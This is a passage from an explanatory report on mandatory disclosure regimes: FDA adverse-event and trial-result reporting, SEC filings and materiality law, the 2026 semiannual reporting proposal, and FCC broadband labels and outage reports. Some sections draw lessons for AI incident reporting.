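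Rhabdomyolysis suits this kind of surveillance because it is rare and a blood test can help confirm it. Reports are much less useful for harms that are already common. A doctor who sees a heart attack in a 65-year-old has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 after a randomised trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among people taking a placebo.

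Most signals lead to something milder than withdrawal, such as a new warning, or to no action at all. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of the potential signals it has found in the reports. The April–June 2025 list shows what the agency had done about each one by 13 March 2026. This lets outsiders see what came of a suspected risk, which they could not do from the raw reports. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, Congress dropped the requirement to screen the database every two weeks in a 2016 law and instead required the agency to publish its criteria for posting signals.

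### The duty to post trial results

Trials can reveal harms that individual reports cannot, but only if other people see the results. Medical journals are an incomplete source. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites an assessment of trial reports in six leading general journals, in which 27.1% of articles gave no information on severe adverse events and 47.4% did not say how many patients had dropped out because of one. Some trials never appear in a journal, and if those are mostly trials in which the drug failed, a doctor who reads every published report will still overestimate the drug.

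In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the National Institutes of Health. The requirement covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and devices if the trials have some link to the United States. It exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest in people, and small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors must register a trial and then submit the main results and adverse events within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. They can obtain a delay in some cases, for instance if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

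For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered, until officials settled the question with detailed regulations that took effect in January 2017. The first results under those regulations were due a year later. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and wrote software to find every trial with results due. They found 4,209 by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), and had posted them, on time or late, for 63.8%. The other 1,523 trials had no posted results, and the monthly compliance rate had stopped improving in July 2018.

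After adjusting for other differences between the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. Sponsors with many trials also did much better than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Companies may comply more often because they have specialist staff and will need the FDA's approval for their next product. But once a company had missed the deadline, its trial was more likely than other late trials to stay unreported.

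The study was possible because sponsors have to register a trial as well as report its results, so anyone can see when results are missing and which sponsor is responsible. DeVito and colleagues used this to publish a regularly updated ranking of sponsors. Outsiders have no comparable way to measure how many adverse events a drug company has failed to report.

In 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. The equivalent share in the earlier study was 36.2%, so compliance may have improved, but the figures are not directly comparable. King & Spalding notes that the agency did not disclose which period it examined.

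### The fine that nobody has paid

The law allows severe penalties. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary from spring 2026, the FDA can seek up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. If the sponsor does not correct them within 30 days of a formal notice, it can face a further $10,000 a day. A sponsor that posted its results a year after the notice could therefore owe about $3.4 million. The government can also withhold federal research grants.

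Before fining a sponsor, the FDA normally sends a pre-notice, a letter asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails, the agency may issue a public notice of noncompliance, and it considers a fine only after that. From 2013 to spring 2026, the FDA sent 232 pre-notices and eight notices of noncompliance, and imposed no fines. It issued the first notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, according to its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page.

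On 30 March 2026 the agency tried a gentler method, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed the registry's quality checks. The number of trials was about 13 times the number of pre-notices it had sent in 13 years. Formal action has continued at its old pace. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

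One argument for this restraint is that the law is meant to get results published, and a letter that achieves this costs less than a legal proceeding. Another is that some of the people responsible are poor targets for a fine of $10,000 a day. A sponsor can make the trial's lead researcher answerable for reporting, and two of the first eight notices went to individual doctors. But a sponsor that would rather hide a bad result can see from the public record that nobody has yet been fined for ignoring the deadline. According to the FDA's reply (2024), the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the agency to publish its pre-notices as well, so that sponsors would at least risk embarrassment.

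Other pressures may matter more. A company applying to sell a new drug has to certify that it has met the registry's requirements, and if it certifies falsely, it risks losing far more than the fine. McDermott also warns that companies could face securities fraud claims if they spoke optimistically to investors about a drug while holding back unfavourable results.

### What would be hard to copy for AI

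California's frontier AI law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models already require developers to report certain incidents, but drug reporting depends on conditions that these laws cannot create on their own.

A doctor who reports a reaction to a medicine can usually name the product, and often the dose and lot number. An AI developer can retrain a model or change its standing instructions without renaming the product, and another company can sell the same model under its own brand. A useful report about an AI model would need the exact version, the date and the tools connected to the model, but users often cannot see these details.

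The FDA also codes adverse events with a standard medical dictionary, so reports of dead liver tissue from two hospitals are counted under the same term. AI developers and regulators have no equally settled way to classify poor legal advice or a subtle flaw in a program, and the person harmed may never find out. Even when someone notices a problem, it may be hard to attribute to AI, because programs written by people also contain flaws. Heart attacks after rofecoxib were similarly hard to attribute to the drug because they are common without it, whereas the muscle damage after cerivastatin was easier to attribute because it is otherwise rare.

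Doctors, pharmacists and patients see a drug's effects independently of its maker and can report them directly to the regulator. Some AI failures also have many witnesses, but if a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, the company's own staff may be the only people who know. Developers have an advantage over drug companies in that they can log how often people use their models, so they could supply the denominator that a PRR lacks. They could report a rate of 15 failures in 10 million conversations, for example, although its accuracy would depend on the company's ability to recognise a failure.

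The FDA also approves a drug's label, can order new warnings, and can end sales by withdrawing approval. The label affects which events require a 15-day alert, because it determines which ones count as unexpected. If an AI law borrowed that test but let developers write their own lists of known risks, a company could avoid urgent reports by listing every failure it could think of. Withdrawal would also be harder for AI models. A regulator could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but it could not recall one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

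## Filings by public companies

Securities law relies on shareholder lawsuits, outside audits and executives' personal liability. Shareholders can, for example, sue a drug company that misleads them about a failed trial. The law applies to companies that list shares on an American exchange or offer them to the general public. It also applies to some that have done neither, generally those with more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) administers the rules, and anyone can read the filings for free in its EDGAR database.

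### The sequence of filings

To sell shares to the public for the first time, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The main part, the prospectus for investors, covers the business, its risks, its plans for the money raised, its executives' pay and up to three years of audited accounts. Anthropic's prospectus is a recent example. SEC staff send questions about the draft, and the company revises it in response. The company cannot complete a sale until the registration takes effect. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are worth buying, so a company with poor prospects can go public if it describes them honestly.

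After that, the company files regular reports, and extra ones when something important happens.

| Form | When it is due | Main contents | Outside accountant's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-K | 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends, depending on the company's size | Annual accounts, business, risks, management's discussion of results | Full audit of the accounts |
| 10-Q | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Quarterly accounts, management's discussion, lawsuits, material changes in risks | Limited review |
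| 8-K | Usually four business days after the event | The event itself, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of the chief executive | Usually none |

In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the events that require an 8-K. A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, not of discovering it, but it must decide "without unreasonable delay". If a retailer discovers on Monday 1 June 2026 that intruders have copied customer records, and concludes on Wednesday 10 June that the theft is material, its 8-K is due on Tuesday 16 June. A drug company has less discretion over when its deadline starts, because its 15 days run from when it first learns of a patient's reaction.

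The retailer must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If it does not yet know the effect, it must say so and amend the filing later. The US attorney general can postpone publication if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

Some companies began using the new item for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked them to report such incidents under a different item, so investors would not mistake a minor breach for a serious one.

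### Materiality

The Supreme Court defined "material" in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a dispute over what a company should have told its shareholders before they voted on a merger. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that "a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote". Put another way, disclosing it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder might consider the fact important. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected that test, partly because managers who feared liability would bury shareholders in trivia.

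Basic v. Levinson (1988) applied the definition of materiality to securities fraud and to events that may never happen. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, then announced one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. Some lower courts had treated merger talks as immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court instead told judges to consider both how likely the event was and how much it would matter to the company.

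Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $100 each, and a rival is discussing an offer of $150 a share. If the talks have a 10% chance of success, they add 10% × $50 = $5 to the expected value of a share, or $500 million across all shares. The company also has a 60% chance of losing a contract worth $30 million, an expected loss of $18 million, or 18 cents a share. A reasonable investor would care far more about the merger, even though it is much less likely than the loss of the contract.

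The Court set no cut-off, and multiplying the probability of an event by its size does not settle every case. A 2% chance of losing $100 a share in a bankruptcy is an average loss of $2 a share, but many investors would worry about it more than about a certain loss of $2. Accountants often treat errors below 5% as immaterial. In 1999 SEC staff warned them not to rely on that rule alone, because a much smaller error can turn a loss into a reported profit.

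A company may keep quiet about a material fact unless a rule requires it to disclose the fact or silence would make another of its statements misleading. In Basic Inc. v. Levinson, for example, Basic could have answered "no comment" instead of denying that it was in merger talks. The materiality test is meant to protect investors, so a product's danger to bystanders is material only if it could also affect the investment, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

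### What makes the filings credible

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists the topics that companies must cover, and its Regulation S-X prescribes the form of their accounts. American companies calculate their figures under generally accepted accounting principles, written by a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Under these principles, a company that receives $1,200 on 1 December for a year's subscription can normally count only $100 as revenue in December. Without a common rule, another company could count all $1,200 in December for the same sale.

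An independent accounting firm audits the annual accounts. It tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. For a quarterly report (Form 10-Q), the accountant carries out a review, which consists mainly of questioning managers and comparing figures. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to change how often companies file, points out that a review gives no basis for such an opinion.

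A public company pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. AI companies, by contrast, negotiate terms with their outside evaluators. According to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), the board asked for comments on whether to revisit its general approach to setting standards.

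The 2002 law also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. This makes it harder for them to blame a subordinate. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

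SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. They ask for explanations or changes, but they do not repeat the audit. They later publish the correspondence, so outsiders can see which passages they questioned and how the company answered.

Investors who bought the securities can also sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement contains a material falsehood, and they do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For other statements, investors usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and must prove intent or recklessness.

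Basic v. Levinson made those suits much easier to bring as class actions. The Court reasoned that the price in an efficient market reflects public information, so judges could presume that investors who traded at the market price had relied on the company's statements. A shareholder can therefore recover money over a false 10-K without having read it.

In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure silence, even if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. Section 11 is stricter, since it also covers leaving required facts out of a registration statement.

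Investor lawsuits are an imperfect deterrent. The company or its insurer usually pays the settlement, so current shareholders largely bear the cost of compensating other investors, and the executives responsible may pay nothing. The suits may also become rarer, because in September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer object to a share offering on the grounds that the company requires investors to arbitrate securities claims rather than sue.

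### Forecasts and risk factors

Investors want to know about a company's plans, but managers who can be sued over every missed forecast have reason not to publish any. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore generally protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. The Act also protects the company if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Neither protection covers forecasts in financial statements or initial public offerings (IPOs), so a forecast in an IPO prospectus carries more legal risk than one made on a later earnings call.

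Risk-factor sections grow long partly because an additional warning costs the company almost nothing, while a missing one could help a plaintiff. Lawyers can also copy warnings from last year's report or from a competitor's. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and that its language became more repetitive and less specific. Three topics, one of them risk factors, accounted for nearly all the growth. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary of up to two pages whenever the risk section exceeds 15 pages.

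Generic warnings do not always protect a company from shareholder lawsuits. Facebook warned investors that other companies might misuse its users' data, and shareholders alleged that it already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed their case to proceed, because presenting a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the event has already happened.

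### Evidence from share prices

Economists at first doubted that these filings helped investors. In 1964 George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s, before the SEC existed, with issues from around 1950. In both periods, the new shares lost about a fifth of their value relative to the market in the first year, so Stigler saw little sign that registration had improved buyers' returns. Critics pointed out that returns varied less in the later period, which could mean that investors had become better at judging what they were buying.

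The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 introduced regular reporting for listed companies. George Benston (1973) tested its effect by comparing companies on the New York Stock Exchange that already published their sales with companies that began to do so only under the Act. He found no measurable benefit in the returns or riskiness of their shares. But the Act also imposed other duties on both groups, and the comparison could not detect any benefit those duties brought equally to all listed companies.

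Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) found a better comparison. The 1934 Act had left out most companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. In 1964 Congress extended it to the larger ones, at first those with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. These companies then had to register, file regular financial reports, give shareholders information before votes, and disclose insiders' trades. Companies listed on exchanges had already been doing this for years, so the change barely affected them.

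The researchers tracked both groups' share prices from the time the legislation was proposed until it took effect, adjusting for market movements and other factors that affect returns. Shares in the over-the-counter companies that the law affected most returned between 11.5 and 22.1 percentage points more than shares in the listed companies. They also rose by about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

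These gains should be net of compliance costs, because investors would have allowed for them. Still, Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, who may have had fewer chances to enrich themselves. They also could not separate the effect of financial reports from the effects of the other new duties. Over-the-counter companies differed from listed ones in ways that statistical adjustments may have missed.

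In 1999 regulators extended the SEC filing requirement to companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an American quotation service for small stocks. Bushee and Leuz (2005) found that most of the companies that had not been filing left the service instead of complying. The shares of those that complied became easier to trade. Mandatory disclosure can evidently benefit investors in companies large enough to afford it while driving other companies into less transparent markets.

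### The proposal for half-yearly reports

From 1955 to 1970, the SEC required American public companies to file half-yearly reports, which contained little more than the main items of an income statement. The SEC replaced these with the quarterly 10-Q in 1970 and has kept the quarterly schedule since.

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of their three 10-Qs. Companies that chose this option would publish two regular reports a year, including the 10-K, instead of four. The new form would keep the 10-Q's content, auditor's review and signed certifications, according to American Legal Blogger's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime* (2026).

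Supporters of optional semiannual reporting expect it to save companies money and make public markets more attractive. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Regime for Public Companies* reports the SEC's estimate that three quarterly reports (10-Qs) cost the average company about $330,000 a year, while one semiannual report (10-S) would cost $132,000, a saving of $198,000. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) argues that companies and their investors should be free to choose the schedule that suits them. FCLTGlobal, a group that promotes long-term investment, says the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. A manager might, for example, delay a research project to meet the quarter's profit forecast.

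The evidence for that distortion is mixed. *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (Alquist and Lewis, 2026) reviews it for a hedge-fund association that has a stake in continued access to the information. One study found that American companies cut investment by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets after they had to report more often. In Britain, however, reporting frequency had no material effect on investment. A study in Singapore found no sign of short-sighted investment, although quarterly reporting reduced the value of small companies by about 5%.

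Alquist and Lewis also argue that the pressure on managers comes from earnings announcements and analysts' forecasts, which the proposal would not change. More than 90% of larger companies' regular filings come with an earnings release, and most companies that switched would probably keep announcing results each quarter. One company that told the SEC it would switch also planned to continue its quarterly releases and close its books every quarter, according to Cooley's *First Companies Indicate They Would Go “Semi-Annual”*. Such a company would save less, and its managers would face much the same pressure. Morningstar's chief executive, Kunal Kapoor, sees merit in half-yearly reports but blames short-termism more on incentives than on reporting frequency, according to Fortune (2026).

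Investors could lose useful information if companies stopped filing 10-Qs, even if earnings releases continued. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News, So Why Keep It?* says the 10-Q is seldom the first news of a company's profits but is valuable as a standard record that makes companies comparable. Companies have more freedom over what they put in a release. The accounting firm Grant Thornton, in *SEC proposal on semiannual reporting*, warns that no assurance framework covers the interim figures in releases and that investors may expect more checking than takes place. Investors in smaller companies could lose more, because those companies issue releases with only 56% of their 10-Qs, according to an SEC figure cited by the law firm Jeffer Mangels.

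Experience in Austria suggests that companies report less detail once reporting becomes voluntary. When the main segment of the Vienna Stock Exchange dropped its quarterly reporting requirement, few companies stopped reporting, but most cut the content, mainly by leaving out the notes to the accounts. Shares in companies that stopped or cut back became harder to trade. The American proposal would also let companies choose their reporting schedule each year. Alquist and Lewis point out that managers would have most to gain from switching when they expected bad news.

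The SEC's own calculation covers only paperwork. It assumes that 20% of eligible companies, or 1,195, would switch:

3 reports × $110,000 × 1,195 companies ≈ $394 million saved a year

The SEC subtracts $159 million from this, or about $133,000 per company, which is roughly what a 10-S costs to prepare. That leaves a net saving of $235 million a year, but the SEC deducts nothing for any harm to investors. The 20% assumption is also uncertain. When Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, only about 9% of companies stopped reporting quarterly. At that rate, the American saving would fall by more than half.

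The omitted harm could be much larger than the saving. Investors who know less may demand a higher return for holding shares, which lowers the price they will pay. A share expected to earn its owner $5 a year forever is worth $62.50 to an investor who requires 8%, but $62.11 to one who requires 8.05%. Alquist and Lewis calculate that this increase of 0.05 percentage points would cost American shareholders between $94.2 billion and $176.9 billion. They assumed the increase rather than estimating it from the rule's likely effects, so the result mainly shows how much depends on an effect that the SEC left out. Older American evidence supports the direction of the effect, since companies that reported more often between 1951 and 1973 had a lower cost of equity.

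The rule is also unlikely to bring many more companies to the stock market. One study that Alquist and Lewis cite attributes only about 7% of the decline in American companies going public since 2000 to the regulatory costs of being public, and quarterly reports are just one of those costs. Four Wharton professors, Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert, conclude that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). The available studies mostly support their conclusion, but the evidence is weakest for the small companies that would save the most relative to their size.

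Several critics would prefer shorter reports to fewer reports. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, asks the SEC in *SEC’s Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* to drop the plan and remove duplicative or immaterial requirements instead. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, also favours simplifying reports over making them less frequent. This approach could save money without making investors wait six months for reviewed accounts.

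Investors have largely opposed the change. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers in which 62% opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, and only 32% expected companies to keep filing quarterly if they had the choice. By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan, according to an accounting professor's count reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Commenters are not a representative sample, but the SEC must respond to significant objections. A former SEC enforcement accountant told Almazora that the one-sided response makes a legal challenge more likely.

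The comment period on the SEC's proposed semiannual reporting option closed on 6 July, and the rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. Accounting Today's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Option Stirs Friction* (2026) gave it a good chance of passing because the commission had three Republican members and no Democrats in May. In November the SEC also proposed reducing what companies must disclose about executives' pay and perks, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

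## Broadband labels and outage reports

In the United States, internet providers must show shoppers a standard label for each plan, and phone companies must report large outages confidentially to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. In July 2026, about two years after the first providers had to display the labels, the FCC voted to relax the label rules.

### What the label shows

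The FCC approved a voluntary broadband label in 2016. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told the agency to make it mandatory. The Act also requires the label to state whether the advertised price is an introductory rate and, if so, what the customer will pay afterwards.

The FCC adopted its broadband label rules in November 2022. They cover internet plans sold on their own to the general public, but not bundles of internet and phone service or contracts negotiated with large businesses. Each label lists the monthly price, the fees, the data allowance and the length of any contract. It also lists typical download and upload speeds and typical latency, the delay before data arrives.

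Providers had to display the full label next to the plan on their websites and make it available in shops and over the phone. They also had to put each customer's current label in the customer's online account. A provider that advertised in Spanish needed a Spanish label too. Providers also had to publish the contents of all their labels in a data file and keep each label for at least two years after they stopped offering the plan to new customers, which mainly served people who were not shopping for a plan. Providers with more than 100,000 subscriber lines had to start displaying labels in April 2024, and smaller ones in October.

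### Patchy compliance

Problems appeared within weeks. New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, found that some providers showed no label and others showed one only after the shopper entered an address. Broadband Breakfast's *Group Points To A Few Early Problems With Broadband Labels* (2024) describes a provider whose "Pricing and other info" link opened a block of fine print that omitted several required facts.

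Jonathan Obar and Boxi Chen of York University in Toronto later scored 35 providers on how well they followed the rules. The average was 5.2 out of 10, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Study Reveals Patchy ISP Compliance With FCC Broadband Label Requirements* (2025). Only 16 providers placed their labels properly at the point of sale, and only six earned full marks for format, although the FCC had supplied templates. Small providers did worst, averaging 3.75.

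The rules also give providers some freedom in how they measure "typical" performance. The Open Technology Institute asked the FCC to at least require providers to disclose how they measure latency, because two figures are comparable only if both companies measured the same thing. Food labels avoid this problem because officials normally check them using a published laboratory method.

In a Consumer Reports survey of people who had shopped for broadband since April 2024, 30% remembered seeing a broadband label, 29% had not seen one and 41% were unsure. Most of those who remembered a label found it helpful (23% of all the shoppers surveyed, compared with 7% who did not).

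There is little sign that providers faced consequences for breaking the rules. Community Networks' *Broadband 'Nutrition Labels'*, an article from a group that campaigns for locally owned networks, says regulators have not meaningfully intervened against them.

### The July 2026 order

The FCC's order *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026) keeps the broadband label's main facts but changes how providers present and store them. The commissioners approved it unanimously.

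| | 2022 rules | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through fees | List each fee | List each fee, give the exact local total, or give a maximum |
| Provider's website | Full label next to the plan | A clearly marked link or icon next to the plan is enough |
| Phone sales | Read out the whole label, or send it during the call | Summarise the main terms |
| Data file | Publish all labels in machine-readable form | No longer required |
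| Old labels | Keep for at least two years | No longer required |

FCC chairman Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, argues that labels with unnecessary detail stop being a quick shopping tool, and that the new ones will also cost providers less. The order's discussion of costs and benefits gives no dollar figure for the saving. Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer group that filed comments with ten other organisations, had complained that providers never quantified the burden.

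Pass-through fees recover costs that providers are charged by governments or by the owners of infrastructure such as utility poles. Providers choose to bill these fees separately. The amounts vary by location, so listing each fee can force a company to produce different labels for different towns. The order therefore allows a single maximum, such as "Up to $13.95 per month", if the label divides it into government and private charges and names the types of fee in each group. The maximum may not be lower than the total any subscriber to the plan pays in these fees.

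Listing a maximum for fees protects customers from an unexpectedly high bill, but it can mislead them when they compare plans. Suppose one provider charges $50 a month plus fees of up to $13.95, and another charges $57 plus fees of up to $4. The second looks cheaper because its maximum total is $61, compared with $63.95 for the first. But in a town where the first provider's fees are $3, its plan costs $53, while the second could cost $61. In 2023 the FCC rejected a maximum, partly because it would not show how one provider's fees compared with another's. The agency now says that long lists of fees also make plans harder to compare.

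The argument for links is that a full label fills most of a phone screen and that small providers struggle to fit labels into old websites. A link must lead directly to the plan's label, without another search or address form. The FCC concedes that fewer people may read a label behind a link. Results from Yelp's restaurant pages suggest that using a link could also weaken the label's effect.

The change to phone sales is easier to defend. Customers who hear an entire label read aloud can't look back at an earlier figure and may remember very little. The summary must still cover the price including monthly fees, any introductory rate and how long it lasts, speeds, latency, the data allowance, contract length and any fee for leaving early. Public Knowledge and its allies accepted a conversational version but wanted providers to send every caller a copy of the label or a link to it. The FCC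 only encourages salespeople to direct callers to the labels online.

The FCC argues that storing old labels burdens small providers, that customers can settle disputes with their bills and contracts, and that the agency can demand past plan data when it investigates. But investigators can obtain only the data a provider has kept. In the same order, the FCC says labels should stay in customers' accounts because bills omit facts such as typical speeds. Old bills may therefore not help a customer prove what speed a discontinued plan had promised.

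In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026), Gomez explains why she voted for the order after dissenting from the 2025 proposal. She would have preferred a complete list of fees, but the final version kept phone sales within the rules and labels available through customers' accounts. At her request, an advisory committee will also report, starting within two years, on whether consumers see and use the labels.

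When the FCC published the order in August 2026, it set 14 September as the effective date but indefinitely delayed the amendments to one paragraph, § 8.1(a). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Streamlined Broadband Label Rules Take Effect September 14* (2026) reported that only the change to fees was delayed. In the order's text, however, all five changes in the table fall within that paragraph and await the Office of Management and Budget's review of their paperwork requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told providers that the FCC might not investigate them for adopting the changes early.

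### What researchers lose without the data files

The FCC (2024) described machine-readable data as data that a computer can easily process without human intervention. A provider could satisfy the rule with a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the two-year cost of 500 plans from 40 providers. One plan costs $40 a month for the first year and $80 for the second, plus a $5 monthly fee. Another costs $60 throughout, with no fees. The first is cheaper in the opening month, at $45, but not over two years:

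First plan: 12 × $45 + 12 × $85 = $1,560

Second plan: 24 × $60 = $1,440

If the providers use the same layout, the researcher can download 40 files, combine them and apply one formula to all 500 plans. The combined table would also show which companies raise prices most after the introductory period, and downloading the files again the next month would show what had changed. Without the files, the researcher has to open 500 labels and, if the comparison needs 12 figures from each, copy 6,000 numbers, then repeat the work for the next month's prices.

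USTelecom, a trade association for providers, told the FCC that third parties could collect the same facts from the labels on providers' websites. Software can do this, but someone has to adapt it to each site and repair it when the site changes. *Robust and Extensible Measurement of Broadband Plans with BQT+* (Koduru, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects plan data by querying providers about what they offer at particular street addresses. The researchers used it to monitor 64 providers over time and, in one study, to compare affordability at more than 124,000 addresses in four states.

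Address-level data of this kind shows what a list of plans cannot, such as which households have no affordable option. It can also help officials judge whether the government's $42 billion broadband subsidy programme is working. But few consumer groups or local newspapers could build and maintain such a tool, while almost any could use a spreadsheet.

The FCC's legal reason for dropping the files is that Congress asked it to have labels displayed to consumers and did not mention researchers. The FCC also found no evidence that anyone had used the files to build a tool that helped consumers. The legal argument is plausible, but the lack of tools is weak evidence against the files, because developers could hardly build a national comparison site when most companies published their files badly or not at all. In Obar and Chen's study, only Comcast's Xfinity earned full marks for its data files.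 The Open Technology Institute compared files from two providers and found different column names and layouts, although the FCC offers a standard template.

A central database, like the SEC's for company filings, might have worked better. Before the FCC wrote its rules, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recommended one so that others could build comparison tools and customised labels from it, according to the trade site Telecompetitor. In the 2026 order, the FCC instead closed its inquiry into whether providers could submit label information directly to the agency.

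Machine-readable files are mainly useful to people other than the buyer, such as reporters and comparison site makers. AI developers could similarly publish safety test results in a common data format alongside their written reports, so outsiders could compare companies without copying figures from hundreds of pages.

### When an outage must be reported

Outage reports follow a separate set of rules, Part 4 of the FCC's regulations. Under the general threshold (FCC, 2004), a company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes).

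| Users potentially affected | Length of outage | User-minutes | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 minutes | 900,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 90 minutes | 900,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 80 minutes | 800,000 | No |
| 100,000 | 20 minutes | 2,000,000 | No, too short |

The word "potentially" means that the company must include people who did not make a call. Some outages of at least 30 minutes count even below 900,000 user-minutes, such as those that could affect certain facilities for 911 emergency calls or the 988 crisis line. The FCC's *Extension of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012) extended outage reporting to internet telephony but postponed a decision on broadband outages.

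Under the FCC's *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, a cable company must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage, then file an initial report within 72 hours of the discovery and a final report within 30 days of it. The first deadline lets officials get involved while people may still be unable to call for help, and the later ones give engineers time to find the cause.

The threshold leaves the company little room for dispute. A phone company can tell whether an outage meets it by multiplying two numbers from its own records, and an auditor with the same records can repeat the calculation. A listed company, however, has to judge whether a cyberattack is material. California's frontier AI law defines reportable incidents by the kind of event rather than by a numerical threshold.

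Precise thresholds can also exclude large outages. A 29-minute failure affecting a million people produces 29 million user-minutes but falls outside the general rule. Companies also have a reason to underestimate how many users were affected. A threshold for AI incidents would be harder to set. A developer can count how many users received a faulty answer if it can recognise the fault, but a count of users would not measure the danger of a stolen model.

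### Why outage reports are confidential

Outage reports were once public. The FCC began requiring them in 1992, after a series of major telephone failures. People could read them at first at the agency's offices in Washington and later online, according to a message on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers.

The policy changed in 2004. After the September 2001 attacks, the Department of Homeland Security warned that detailed accounts of network failures could help terrorists find weak points. Companies also worried that competitors would use the reports against them. Under the FCC's *Availability of reports filed under this part* (2021), the agency presumes that outage reports are confidential, and anyone who wants to see one must make a formal request.

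The FCC can still use outage reports to spot repeated failures and press companies to fix them, but customers cannot use them to choose a more reliable phone company, and researchers cannot check whether the FCC acted on a pattern of outages. The broadband label does not supply the missing information. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, complained to the FCC that the labels focus on cost and neglect reliability. Publishing annual outage totals for each company, without the location or technical cause of any failure, would give customers some information about reliability while revealing much less that an attacker could use than the full reports would.

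## Transparency reports by online platforms

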